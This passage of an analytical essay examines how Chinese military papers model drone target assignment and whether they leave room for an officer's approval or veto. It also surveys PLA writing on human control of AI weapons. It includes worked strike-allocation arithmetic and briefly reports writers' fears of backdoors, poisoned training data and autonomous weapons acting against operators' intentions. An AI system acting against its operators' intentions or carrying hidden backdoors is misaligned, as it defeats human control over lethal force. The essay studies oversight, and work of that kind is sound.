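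The variation in steps 2 and 4 keeps the search from settling on a local optimum, a plan that no small change can improve even though a much better one exists elsewhere. In KeAi's *Energy learning hyper-heuristic algorithm for cooperative task assignment of heterogeneous UAVs* (2026), a publisher's notice about a paper in the journal *Defence Technology*, Mou Chen of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics names local optima and slow convergence as the problems to solve. Xu and colleagues judged their method in much the same terms. With 5 reconnaissance drones and 25 targets, it scored 0.264 on average, against 0.218 for a genetic algorithm, an older search method, but it took about 46 times as long.

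Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences and the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology published a more elaborate model in *Cooperative Task Allocation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm* (2025). The stated scenario is a rescue, in which drones survey people in need, deliver supplies and check the result. But the paper's diagram labels the delivery tasks "AT", and its cost formula multiplies each drone's value by the chance that its task fails, as if failure meant losing the drone. The three steps also resemble an ordinary strike sequence of reconnaissance, attack and damage assessment, so the researchers may have adapted a combat model, though the mathematics would work for either use.

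In this model, a central node collects information and assigns tasks. The variable xᵢₖ is 1 if drone *i* receives task *k* and 0 otherwise. The constraints cover each drone's range and load, the order of the tasks and the periods in which some tasks must happen, and they require every task on every target to happen exactly once. The software then searches for an assignment that minimizes lost reward, cost and completion time.

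These aims conflict, so the result is a set of plans, known as a Pareto front, in which no plan can be improved on one aim without getting worse on another. A person or a rule still has to pick one, so an officer could decide here too. Wang Shuangyu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *基于改进NSGA-Ⅲ算法的多无人机协同目标分配*, also calculate a Pareto front, for drone strikes, and then take the "relatively optimal" solution as the strike plan. The Chinese sentence describing this choice has no subject, so it is unclear whether software or a person makes it. One of the five authors works in an office of the PLA Air Force's Equipment Department, which makes the paper somewhat better evidence of military interest than one written entirely by academics.

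### Two drones and two targets

The basic problem behind these models is called weapon-target assignment, and a case with two drones is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose that drones A and B face a radar worth 10 points and a fuel truck worth 6. Drone A has a 0.8 chance of destroying the radar and a 0.6 chance of destroying the truck. For drone B the chances are 0.7 and 0.5. Each drone can strike once. The software looks for the plan that minimises the value expected to survive:

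Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vⱼ is the value of target *j*, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that drone *i* destroys it. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if drone *i* attacks target *j* and 0 otherwise. Π multiplies the target's chances of surviving each attack. Any number to the power of 0 is 1, so a drone that doesn't attack the target has no effect on the product. Σ adds up the results for all the targets.

Sending drone A to the radar and drone B to the truck leaves 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.5 = 5.0 points. The reverse leaves 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.4 = 5.4. Sending both to the radar leaves 6.6, and sending both to the truck leaves 11.2. The software therefore selects the first option, which leaves the fewest points.

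Now suppose an officer has a veto. Let aⱼ be 1 if the officer approves target *j* and 0 if not, and add the constraint xᵢⱼ ≤ aⱼ, so no drone can attack a target without approval. If the officer refuses the radar, the best remaining plan is to send both drones to the truck, which leaves 11.2 points. Ten of those points are for the radar, whose survival the formula counts as a failure even if the officer refused the strike because the radar stands next to a hospital.

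A veto is only one way for the officer to change the result:

| What the officer does | Change to the model | What the drones do | Expected surviving value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves both targets | a₁ = a₂ = 1 | A attacks the radar, B the truck | 5.0 |
| Takes the radar off the target list | The radar's term disappears | Both attack the truck | 1.2 |
| Raises the truck's value from 6 to 12 | V₂ = 12 | A attacks the truck, B the radar | 7.8 |
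| Refuses the radar before launch | a₁ = 0 | Both attack the truck | 11.2 |
| Calls off drone A after launch | A's attack does not happen | B attacks the truck | 13.0 |

Removing the radar from the list and refusing it before launch lead to the same attacks but very different scores, because the radar is still counted in the sum only if it is refused. Calling off drone A in flight is worse for the attacker than refusing the radar beforehand, because the drone can no longer help against the truck.

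### Where the officer could enter

Xu and colleagues assume that the command centre already knows how many targets there are and roughly where they are. Their algorithm starts from that target list, so if anyone checks the list, they do it outside the model.

*Cooperative Task Allocation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm* requires that each listed target receive its task. In a strike model with that rule, the list would matter even more. An officer could not protect the radar by setting its value to zero, because the software would still have to attack it and would send B, keeping the better drone for the truck. Vetoing the attack on the radar would leave the software with no permitted plan. The officer would have to remove the radar from the list or get someone to change the rule.

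A commander who values the truck above the radar makes the drones swap targets without approving or refusing a strike. But software may also set these values. Ding, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *An Unmanned Cluster Collaborative Strike Allocation Algorithm Considering Target Attributes*, object that existing models rely on experience to judge targets. They propose entropy-weighted TOPSIS, a formula that ranks each target by how close it comes to an ideal one and gives more weight to attributes that differ more between targets. If the targets differ greatly in size but hardly at all in the danger they pose, size will count for more, even if a commander thinks danger matters more. People still choose which attributes go into the formula.

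*Target Weight Calculation Method Based on FAHP Method and Image Contrast Damage Evaluation Method*, by Peng, Liu and colleagues, leaves more room for human judgement at the start. FAHP, the fuzzy analytic hierarchy process, usually begins with experts comparing criteria in pairs. The software then updates the weights in real time using images of damage from earlier strikes. By the second wave, the weights might be very different from those an officer originally agreed to.

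Adding a human veto to such a model would not be difficult, since researchers often add constraints of similar complexity. *考虑目标期望摧毁概率的多无人机任务分配方法* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2021) adds one to stop the software from sending too many weapons at one target. *Weapon-target assignment in UAV cluster based on pheromone heuristic wolf pack algorithm*, a forerunner of the paper by Fei and colleagues, has constraints on task completion, kill effectiveness and the number of drones used up.

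Systems that learn to assign targets can use a mask, which removes some options before the software chooses. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Method for Collaborative Target Assignment Against Heterogeneous UAV Swarms* (2026) uses one to exclude unavailable interceptors and to prevent several from firing at the same target. A mask could also remove any target that an officer has refused.

However, the absence of aⱼ from a model does not mean that no officer approves the strike. If an officer approves every target on the list, every aⱼ is 1 and the constraint has no effect, so the software gives the same answer without it. An officer might also accept or reject the finished plan outside the software. The published equation would be the same in both cases, and also if nobody approved anything.

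It also matters exactly what the officer approved. Bi and colleagues list reassigning tasks in limited time after sudden events among the field's unsolved problems. Suppose the enemy shoots down drone A on its way to the radar. The software would send B to the radar, because that leaves 9.0 points and keeping B on the truck would leave 13.0. B can switch without further approval if the officer approved the two targets, but if the officer approved the original plan, the switch needs a new decision, and there may be no time for one.

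*Autonomous Attack Decision-making of Missile Swarm on Ground Targets* (Xu Yibo, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes a swarm of loitering munitions that decide for themselves whether to break off an attack. Most of the team are at the National University of Defense Technology. Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then crash into it. The targets here are moving vehicles or other well-defended objects on the ground. Each munition carries a neural network that recognises targets and estimates how badly earlier strikes have damaged them. In the last moments of its approach, the munition checks the target again and decides whether to continue. In simulation, this saved ammunition because munitions did not strike targets that others had already destroyed.

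The scenario assumes that the munitions cannot communicate, so no operator could call them off or otherwise intervene during the attack. Because this is a stated condition, it is much firmer evidence about human control than a missing aⱼ. An officer could still have chosen the area, decided what counted as a target and authorised the launch.

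## How scarce is discussion of human control in the technical journals?

No published study appears to have counted how often Chinese military technical papers discuss human control. The belief that they rarely do rests mainly on the RAND survey, in which Wang and colleagues found little attention to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, uncontrolled AI agency, political instability or the risk of escalation. They don't give percentages for these topics or count the papers that mention a person who approves, changes or stops an attack.

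Of the four, uncontrolled AI agency is the closest to the subject of human control, but it usually means an AI system that pursues its own aims and that nobody can control, which is a separate issue from who approves a strike. An author could also write at length about escalation without saying who fires.

The comparison behind RAND's finding is also uneven, because it sets a largely technical Chinese literature against American policy analysis. Wang and colleagues say that specialists in other countries often discuss these problems, and cite another RAND paper, on artificial general intelligence and national security. American engineers who work on target assignment may write just as little about weapons of mass destruction.

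Even escalation gets some discussion, though little. Wang and colleagues themselves quote researchers at the National University of Defense Technology who warn that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military intervention by a "hegemonic country", evidently the United States.

The RAND team is more definite about "politically reliable" AI, meaning AI whose output stays within the Party's line. They found no PLA article or report specifically about developing it, although other Chinese government bodies were then regulating AI-generated content and penalising output that defames the PLA. This finding is about the Party's control of software, which is a separate matter from an officer's power to call off a strike.

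### What earlier surveys found

Older surveys found much more concern about escalation. For his 2020 CSET study, Ryan Fedasiuk sorted the arguments in 58 articles by their implications for military capabilities and for strategic stability, which is roughly how little reason nuclear powers have to strike first. The writers most often argued that AI could make miscalculation or escalation more likely and weaken a country's ability to retaliate. But they were especially worried about American weapons, such as an AI-enabled anti-ship missile that might overwhelm Chinese air defences, so their concern doesn't necessarily mean they wanted tighter control of Chinese weapons.

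Sam Bresnick's 2024 report for CSET started from a larger pool. Bresnick searched CNKI for titles and abstracts from 2020 to 2022 that combined "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with "deterrence", "strategic stability" or similar terms, or that combined "weapon" with "artificial intelligence". The search produced 130 relevant articles, and Bresnick read them all in full. Of the 59 that the report concentrates on, PLA affiliates wrote 20 and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the writers Bresnick cites thought that emerging technologies could damage strategic stability, and some also feared that AI-enabled equipment would reach terrorists.

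Those search terms were likely to turn up worries about escalation, since an article on AI and deterrence almost has to discuss it. The published list also gives the Chinese for "nuclear weapons" as 威慑, which means "deterrence". If this is more than a misprint, Bresnick never searched for the Chinese term for nuclear weapons, although the search for "weapon" would have caught many of the same articles.

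A third study, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, used different search terms on CNKI and gives a different impression. It analyses 140 articles with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in the title. They overwhelmingly urge China to embrace AI, and caution is rare. In one exception, Li Hao and Du Yanbo warn that reforms based on a vague idea of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

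| Survey | Texts | Selection | Finding on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET (Fedasiuk) | 58, from 2016–2020 | Articles on AI and future weapons | Escalation and miscalculation are the commonest worries about stability |
| *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* | 140, from 1988–2022 | "Intelligent" and "military" in the title | Caution is rare |
| CSET (Bresnick) | 59 out of 130, from 2020–2022 | AI terms paired with deterrence, stability or weapons | Most cited writers expect harm to strategic stability |
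| Wang and colleagues | Over 100, mostly from 2024–2025 | 16 mainly technical journals, plus news media | Little on escalation or uncontrolled AI |

RAND's and Bresnick's findings on escalation probably differ because the two teams selected different journals, not because Chinese writers stopped worrying about escalation after 2022. Bresnick lists the seven journals that supplied the most articles, 24 of the 59 between them, and none is among RAND's 16. The most frequent is *National Defense Technology* (国防科技), which is easy to confuse with the *Journal of National University of Defense Technology* on RAND's list. Because the teams read mostly different publications, their findings don't conflict and cannot show a trend.

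*The US Factor* shows that a full-text count is feasible. Its author ran more than 800,000 Chinese characters through word-counting software and found that 90 of the 140 articles mention the United States, more often than all other countries combined. Nobody seems to have done the same for phrases about human control. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) address a closer subject in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*. They find "many shades of grey" in how China understands the relation between people and machines, but they describe attitudes and do not measure how often the subject comes up.

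### Approval, safety and law

"Human control" is also too broad a category for a count, because it covers three subjects and an author might discuss some but not others. The first is operator approval, or whether a person has to agree before a weapon fires. The second is safety engineering, such as an abort function, a safe response to a lost radio link, or tests that show when the software fails. The third is law and ethics, including the duty to spare civilians and who is responsible for a mistake.

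There is only indirect evidence for operator approval. For example, researchers who study how to present a computer's options to officers assume that somebody will choose among them. That officer might be choosing a strike, or a general plan hours before any drone meets a target.

Safety engineering receives more attention, though mostly as testing. Bresnick found writers who said nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and that the tests are expensive and can be dangerous. Some wanted common standards and test datasets. Others argued that everyone involved, from device makers to end users, should test their products before linking them into larger systems.

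In *Compliance by Design III* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako examines China's armed export drones and AI-enabled targeting systems and finds little public evidence that the drones' designers built in abort functions or automatic target discrimination from the start. Mako would have missed any abort function that a manufacturer did not advertise. Mako also does not survey the technical journals, and concedes that Western systems are not uniformly transparent either.

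Chinese military authors write about law and ethics, but apparently not much. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, found no public PLA policy on the subject and "only a handful" of PLA sources with some authority. These include two journal articles. In 2019 specialists at the Academy of Military Sciences asked how to establish accountability when an intelligent weapon destroys a civilian target by mistake. In 2021 Zhang and Yang, at the National University of Defense Technology, argued in PLA-funded research that the best weapon system currently combines humans and machines, because it keeps the safety and stability of human judgement.

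Zhang and Yang cited only foreign publications. Metcalf explains that PLA researchers worried about accountability will often summarise Western research on it, because recommending policy is the Party's role. A survey that excludes passages about foreign debates would therefore miss some of the best evidence of such concern.

### What the journals discuss instead

The most practical worry is a shortage of data. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and some of the writers Bresnick read doubted that exercises could prepare software for real combat. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data existed only on paper. Wang and colleagues found the same shortage in 2024 and 2025, for instance under water, where sensors have a limited view and few datasets exist. Researchers proposed collecting more data, generating artificial data and designing algorithms that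 need fewer examples.

Writers in Bresnick's sample also distrust the algorithms. They called current AI "weak" and said it could not tell combatants from non-combatants. Bresnick groups their complaints under headings taken from the debate on trustworthy AI. "Explainability", meaning whether people can understand why the software gave an answer, has eight entries. "Controllability" has two: that military AI should be restricted because of doubts about control, and that humans may be unable to control AI completely. Bresnick presents these as examples, not a tally, so the counts don't show how much Chinese authors care about each topic.

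By 2025 the complaints included hallucinations, in which an AI system invents information, and "information cocoons", in which officers overlook whatever the software doesn't show them. Wang and colleagues say that many researchers "in the academic sphere" worry about hallucinations, but they cite an article in PLA Daily, so their claim is poor evidence of what the journals contain.

All three surveys of Chinese concerns cover enemy deception. Fedasiuk already reported fears of adversarial examples, which are inputs an opponent designs to make software err, such as a pattern that causes it to classify a tank as a lorry. The writers Bresnick reviewed also worried about tampering with training data. Those in the RAND survey discuss fake signals, maps and videos, hidden backdoors and malicious code. Researchers at the PLA's Army Research Institute developed a way to rate how vulnerable different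 PLA AI systems are.

Officers' poor grasp of AI is another old complaint, which Fedasiuk found in the articles from 2016 to 2020. More recent authors propose a standard curriculum, a library of examples of human-machine teamwork, and temporary postings to major national construction projects where PLA staff could practise with AI. Writers who want officers better trained assume that officers will still have decisions to make.

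The PLA has a standing complaint about the "five incapables", which include officers who cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions on their own. Wang and colleagues suggest watching whether the PLA uses advanced AI to make up for such shortcomings. Using software this way could easily reduce the officer's part in a decision, whereas better training would strengthen it.

### Is a demand for reliability a demand for human control?

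Engineers can demand reliability without demanding human control. Suppose that software labels 200 vehicles as military or civilian and gets 95 per cent of them right, making 10 mistakes. If an operator checks the labels and catches 8 of the mistakes, 2 remain. Software that is right 99 per cent of the time also leaves 2 mistakes, with nobody checking. An engineer who measures only the error rate would rate the two arrangements equally, although only the first includes a person who can overrule the software.

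Greater reliability can even become an argument for removing the human operator. The writers Bresnick studied feared that jamming would cut the links between drones and their operators. Some wanted better communications, while others wanted more autonomy so that drones would depend less on those links. Both would make drones more reliable under attack, but more autonomy does so by making the operator less necessary.

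Some of the complaints imply that a human makes the decision. Chinese writers feared that people would not trust recommendations they couldn't understand, which matters only if those people are free to reject the recommendations. The concern with controllability comes closer to discussing human control, especially where writers say that losing control of an AI system could lead to escalation. But they could mean either that a commander should be able to stop the system or that the software should stay within its design limits.

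Complaints about scarce data or enemy deception are therefore not evidence either way about human control. Complaints about explainability and AI literacy are weak evidence that the author expects a person to take part. The two entries on controllability are better evidence, but neither mentions who approves a strike.

### Do Western engineers discuss it more?

Nobody seems to have counted how many American or European engineering papers on swarms and target assignment discuss human control, either. Without that count, nobody can say whether the subject is unusually rare in the Chinese journals or whether engineers everywhere leave it to others. Wang and colleagues cite three foreign papers on swarms to show that the Chinese interest in dividing up tasks is normal, but they don't report whether those papers mention an operator.

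The nearest figures come from studies of other subjects, and they suggest that engineers seldom discuss the wider consequences of their work. According to *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026), about 7 per cent of nearly 50,000 robotics papers mention broader social or ecological effects. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers for words such as "accountability", "moral" and "privacy". In leading AI and robotics conferences they found at most about 12 matches per 1,000 titles. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) aims to help start a discussion of harmful uses among roboticists, which suggests that its authors thought the field discussed them too little.

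These figures make a low Chinese rate unsurprising, but they cannot replace a direct comparison between Chinese and other journals, because neither study measured how often papers discuss human control and both used international collections that include work by Chinese authors.

Some European military projects do focus on human control, at least of the flying. *HADRON* (Casado Fauli, Malizia and colleagues, 2024) describes a Belgian project to make drone swarms easier for people to control. The project includes a command station from which an expert pilot supervises several drones, and it also aims to reduce the mental load on operators.

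STEADFAST, a Dutch project that develops teams of people and drones for soldiers and first responders, covers ethics in a separate report. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) examines when "meaningful human control" can exist in systems designed to act faster than unaided humans. Someone who read only the project's papers on algorithms might miss this question. A reader of Chinese technical papers could miss similar work for the same reason, and the PLA might not publish the ethics report at all.

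Target assignment is probably the fairest subject for a comparison, because engineers in different countries start from much the same mathematics. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), which had funding from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, cites early American work, such as Alan Manne's "A target-assignment problem", and a recent review in the Chinese-sponsored journal *Defence Technology*. If Australian and American authors leave the officer out of their models as often as Chinese authors do, we can infer little about China from the omission.

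### A count that would settle it

A proper study would pair each Chinese paper with a Western one on the same problem, of similar length and from about the same year. The Chinese papers could come from *Acta Armamentarii* and *Modern Defense Technology*, and the Western ones from journals such as the American *Military Operations Research*. The researchers would draw papers at random within each topic, so that neither group has more papers on radar, for example. They would also need a third group of papers, published by Chinese military authors in English-language journals abroad. If those authors mention operators more often abroad than at home, the journal matters more than the author's nationality.

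Before looking for human control, coders should decide whether each paper contains a decision about force at all. A paper on formation flying may not, and including it would lower the rate without telling anyone much. They should then record approval, safety, and law or ethics separately, with matching lists of terms in the two languages:

| Subject | English terms | Chinese terms | What to exclude |
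|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approval | Human in the loop, operator approval, veto | 人在回路, 指挥员确认, 人工授权 | Control of a drone's flight path |
| Safety engineering | Abort, fail-safe, lost link | 中止攻击, 故障安全, 失联保护 | Higher accuracy alone |
| Law and ethics | Law of armed conflict, proportionality, accountability | 武装冲突法, 比例原则, 问责 | Ethics approval for an experiment |

The lists leave out "control" on its own because it is as ambiguous as 控制 is in Chinese. Prates and colleagues had to drop the word because robotics papers use it to refer to control systems. Coders should also read a random set of papers in which the search found no matches.

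Counting mentions would give a passing remark about an officer in a paper's introduction the same weight as a working veto, though the remark is weak evidence of how the system would work. It would be better to record whether each paper only mentions a human role, states it as a requirement, builds it into its model or tests it with real operators.

Coders who know that a paper is Chinese may read more into what it leaves out. The researchers could reduce this bias by translating the relevant passages into English, removing names and institutions, and mixing them with passages from Western papers. Two people would code each passage independently. Other people who read Chinese would check a sample against the originals, because a translator may have added a human subject that the Chinese sentence lacks.

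A study comparing Chinese and Western papers would need a larger sample than RAND's. If 5 per cent of Chinese papers and 15 per cent of Western ones mentioned operator approval, the study would need about 140 papers from each side to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the true shares were 5 and 10 per cent, it would need about 435 from each side.

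A language model could do much of the reading. In *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics*, DeepSeek-V3 processed the full text of nearly 50,000 papers for about $250 and had to support its classifications with quotations. The authors argue that the large sample evens out the model's mistakes, but this is true only of random mistakes. If the model recognised "human in the loop" more reliably than 指挥员确认 ("commander's confirmation"), a larger sample would only make a false difference between the countries look more certain. People would therefore first have to code a few hundred papers in each language and check the model's classifications against their own.

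Obtaining the full Chinese texts would probably be harder than paying for the analysis. Researchers without them could still run a smaller pilot on target assignment using only journals open to readers abroad, but they could not assume that the results held for the closed journals.

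## What do Chinese military writers say when they do discuss human control?

Writers in PLA Daily regularly discuss human control, though engineers in the technical journals rarely seem to. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles that the newspaper published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number that explicitly left the final decision, or the responsibility for it, with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, or about three a week. The usual argument is that AI may sort sensor data, draft options and save time, but a commander decides and answers for the result.

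The PLA therefore does not ignore human control, although the engineering journals alone could give that impression. It is less clear what the newspaper's writers mean by a "final" decision, and some of them expect people to play a much smaller part in future.

### What Lim's count can show

The rise from 45 to 153 looks less dramatic given the growth in writing about AI generally. By Lim's count, PLA Daily published 967 articles on AI in 2018 and 2,513 in 2025. If all the articles that affirm the commander's authority are among these, their share rose from about 4.7 per cent to about 6.1 per cent.

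Some of the affirming articles may fall outside the AI count, because Lim took them from a subset of roughly 57,000 articles that deal with AI, command or Party control. If 20 of the 153 fell outside it in 2025 and none did in 2018, the 2025 share would be 5.3 per cent, and less than half of the rise would remain. Even if the AI count includes all the affirming articles, the difference between the two years is small. If the underlying share had not changed, random variation would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

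A better comparison would be with articles that link AI to command, since an article on AI in hospitals has no reason to mention a commander's authority. Lim reports that the number of articles on AI and command roughly tripled, while the affirmations grew 3.4-fold. A writer on the subject was therefore about as likely in 2025 as in 2018 to add that the commander makes the final decision. The figures support Lim's claim that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced this message, but they don't show that writers on AI and command have become more insistent about it.

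Lim identified the articles by searching for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases, such as "the commander decides", "humans bear final responsibility" and "human-in-the-loop", and did not sort them by hand. Lim acknowledges that this measures how often the paper frames the issue in certain ways. It is hard to tell from a search whether a writer is endorsing a phrase, describing the American military or predicting that the phrase will soon be out of date.

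*把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (Sheng, Liang and Song, 12 November 2026), which appeared after the end of Lim's period, discusses how AI is changing the way forces fight together. It predicts that people will move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and may finally end up "out of the loop". The next sentence calls people the "final arbiters" (最终裁决者). A keyword search could easily count that phrase as an affirmation of human authority, despite the prediction just before it.

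Headlines are a poor guide to what an article argues. PLA Daily's *军规先于算法* ("military rules before algorithms", 2026) opens with the point that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only through organisation, tactics and command, though its title sounds like a demand to restrain machines.

Most articles on AI do not explicitly affirm human control. Zhang Xicheng, in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (25 November 2026), compares preparing for intelligent warfare to a quiz question that goes to whoever presses the buzzer first. Zhang describes algorithms as deeply involved in allocating fire and complains of units that receive new equipment but plan operations from old habit, but does not mention who approves a strike. A reader could reasonably attribute this omission either to indifference to human control or to the fact that the commentary is a short piece about a different subject, the need to prepare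 faster.

### Lim's argument about the purge

Lim uses the count in a larger argument about Xi Jinping. On 24 January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, head of its Joint Staff Department. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Zhang Shengmin was the only one left of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022, and he had made his career in discipline inspection and had never commanded troops in the field.

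The PLA was therefore insisting that experienced commanders are irreplaceable while it was running short of them. Lim thinks the purge and the enthusiasm for AI have the same cause: Xi does not fully trust the army's competence, so he removes commanders and hopes that machines will make up for their loss.

The main objection is that the two trends may have little to do with each other. PLA Daily's coverage of AI had been growing for years before January 2026, and armed forces worldwide are rushing to adopt the technology. The PLA would probably be doing the same even if Xi trusted all his generals. Counts of newspaper articles can show that the PLA praises commanders while Xi dismisses them, but not why he dismisses them. To show why, Lim would need signs that software has taken over work the purged officers or their staffs used to do.

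The argument also conflates commanders at very different levels. A vacancy on the Central Military Commission may well harm planning for a war over Taiwan, but it does not remove the brigade officer who approves a missile launch, whose role is much closer to what engineers and lawyers mean by human control.

Nothing appears in the newspaper without authorisation, so Lim treats its repeated message as evidence of "institutional commitment", not of what officers privately believe. That inference is fair for a message repeated over eight years but too strong for any single essay, because the editors also print contradictory views, which they cannot all mean as PLA policy. Metcalf describes a 2021 column in which one writer, Liang, expected unmanned systems to carry out nearly all combat. The other, Hong, replied that fighting might be unmanned but that people must control it and hold the "right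 to fire".

### People decide and machines advise

The most common position in PLA Daily is a division of labour between people and machines. According to an essay of 3 December 2026, algorithms calculate quickly, recognise patterns and handle masses of information, while people understand complicated situations, make value judgements and bear the ultimate responsibility. Zhang and Meng (2026), in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, write that the human brain judges quality and the machine judges quantity (人脑定性、机器定量). In their account, software might analyse many intercepted messages to work out an enemy commander's habits, then list possible plans with the odds and downsides of each. They consider the best choice to be a plan that is good enough and adapts well, because the ideal plan keeps changing.

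Older surveys found much the same division. Pollpeter and Kerrigan's newspaper survey for CNA, an American research organisation, covers 2017 to 2020. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, looked at all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Of these, 132 dealt with the military use of AI, including 40 on decision-making and 27 on unmanned weapons. Because the sample includes every theory article from that year, the choice of search terms could not have skewed it.

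Many of the 2023 writers worried about losing control. They warned that an unmanned weapon might act against its operator's intentions, that biased training data might cause malfunctions, and that military operations might move faster than politicians could decide and escalate a crisis by accident. Some wanted a human in the loop because they feared that a system with no understanding of the laws of war might kill innocent people indiscriminately. Wang and colleagues found little about most of these risks in their mostly technical sample for RAND. Takagi gives the number of articles that discuss the uses of AI but not the number that discuss its dangers, so the survey doesn't show how many writers gave these warnings.

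The same year's articles also include a three-phase forecast in which people lose their leading role. In the first phase, AI improves a commander's decisions, for example by finding similar past wars. In the second, it writes reconnaissance plans, firing plans and eventually whole operational plans from the commander's guidance. In the third, it is used in everything from planning to combat and dominates battlefield decisions. Takagi reports the view that AI will probably reach the third phase, since it may come to outperform most commanders.

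Some writers sidestep the known problems of AI by suggesting that many difficulties of conventional warfare may become irrelevant, as London's manure problem did. The city had 300,000 horses early in the twentieth century, and nobody solved the serious problem of their manure, which disappeared when cars replaced carriages. A PLA Daily essay of October 2026 begins with a related remark by Friedrich Engels, that technical advances force changes in how armies fight, often against the commander's will. The horse analogy is a poor argument about control, because cars ended the manure problem by replacing the horses, while somebody must still decide whom more capable weapons may kill.

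These articles give two different reasons for keeping people in charge, and only the second will last. The first is that current AI is not good enough. Some of the writers in Takagi's survey expect humans to rule the battlefield until the "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. This reason gets weaker as the software improves, and Sheng and colleagues already describe algorithms as close to or better than people at recognising images, planning routes and generating plans.

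The second reason is responsibility. A 2025 article that Lim cites argues that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war, which would be true however good the software became. Like Liu Kui's call for accountability, this argument supports oversight, but an army can have oversight without anyone looking at the target before a strike.

In August 2026 the theory journal *China Military Science*, which carries more weight than a newspaper column, printed two articles on AI and command. One was by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu wanted algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decision-making in real time, according to InternetUA's *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (2026), which appears to be a Ukrainian translation of a Bloomberg report. The other article,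 by scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology, called for stronger joint decision-making by people and machines, with software helping commanders process information and develop plans.

The news account does not specify which decisions Zhu had in mind. "Automating" them could mean automatically choosing the fastest route for a convoy or automatically firing at an aircraft. The word was also translated from Chinese into Ukrainian, probably by way of English, so it may not match Zhu's original wording. The wording matters because Zhu is senior, and "automating" decisions sounds like a step beyond advising on them.

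### Delegation within limits

Sheng and colleagues explain more fully than most how a commander might keep final authority over machines that act faster than people can. They want commanders to exercise control in advance, rather than when the machines act, by setting the rules of engagement, the limits of each unit's authority and the logic by which units cooperate. Many "micro decision centres" (微决策中心) would then sense, judge, decide and act for themselves under those rules. Sheng and colleagues expect this to be quicker than passing orders down a hierarchy and harder for an enemy to paralyse.

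They want the chain of decisions to include points at which a person reviews the result (人工审核节点), and they want a system to hand a question to a human automatically when it has low confidence in its answer. They also want stability tests before any system enters service.

Suppose an air-defence commander expects a drone attack at night. The commander sets a rule that the software may fire at anything that enters a certain block of airspace below 300 metres and fails to identify itself. Twelve objects arrive over two minutes. The software classifies nine of them as hostile with at least 90 per cent confidence and the other three with lower confidence.

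| Arrangement | What the commander decides that night | Objects the commander examines |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Whether to fire at each object | 12, with ten seconds for each |
| On the loop | Whether to interrupt the software | As many as the commander can follow |
| Out of the loop, with review of uncertain cases | The rule, and what to do about the three doubtful objects | 3 |
| Out of the loop, without review | The rule | None |

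The commander could claim to be the final arbiter in every row, because the rule, the responsibility and the power to change the rule all belong to the commander. The phrase that Lim's search finds, and that PLA writers often repeat, is compatible with examining all twelve objects or none.

Another weakness of having humans review only uncertain cases is that the software determines which cases those are. If one of the nine "certain" objects is a rescue helicopter with a broken transponder, the system may misidentify it with 95 per cent confidence, and nobody will check. An enemy who wants to deceive the software will try to produce this kind of confident mistake. Sheng and colleagues list such deception among the risks, but the remedies they suggest are a dispersed network and automatic monitoring. They discuss human review in a separate paragraph, on software whose reasoning nobody can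 follow.

*把握军事智能体建设规律*, an August PLA Daily essay by Kong, Chen and Sun (2026), discusses "military agents" (军事智能体), which can identify targets, assess a situation and plan actions on their own. Kong, Chen and Sun want a "human in the loop" (人在回路) structure and ask the PLA to work out which steps people should lead and which the agents should complete alone, but they do not propose an answer. Their recommendations repeatedly use 要 ("should" or "must"), which shows that they are describing what they want rather than what exists. This wording also suggests that they did not consider the question settled.

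Kong and colleagues ask who should bear responsibility when an agent decides by itself to kill, a question they say the PLA must answer to win future wars. They do not rule out such decisions, but they call for several safety valves, emergency mechanisms and ethical red lines that respect humanitarian principles. Under a heading about preserving the "principal position" of people (人的主体地位), they discuss training rather than a human veto. They want soldiers and commanders to keep up their own skills so that they can still fight if the software fails.

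Delegation also matters when units lose contact with headquarters. Zhang and Meng write that individual soldiers, drones and command centres will become "nodes" that have some ability to think for themselves and need not wait passively for orders. If an attack knocks out a command post, the remaining nodes can share information and keep up a basic cycle of "cognition". This passage is about observing and judging. Zhang and Meng do not say in it whether a drone that has lost its commander may also fire, though an analyst would learn more about human control from that than from the rest of the essay.

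Another essay, PLA Daily's *善于向“柔性指挥”要战斗力* (October 2026), argued for "flexible command", with centralised, unified command as a condition. Its methods included "dynamic delegation" (动态授权). Chinese writing on flexible command can use the same word for a general giving more discretion to a colonel and for a colonel giving more to a machine.

### AI that agrees with the commander

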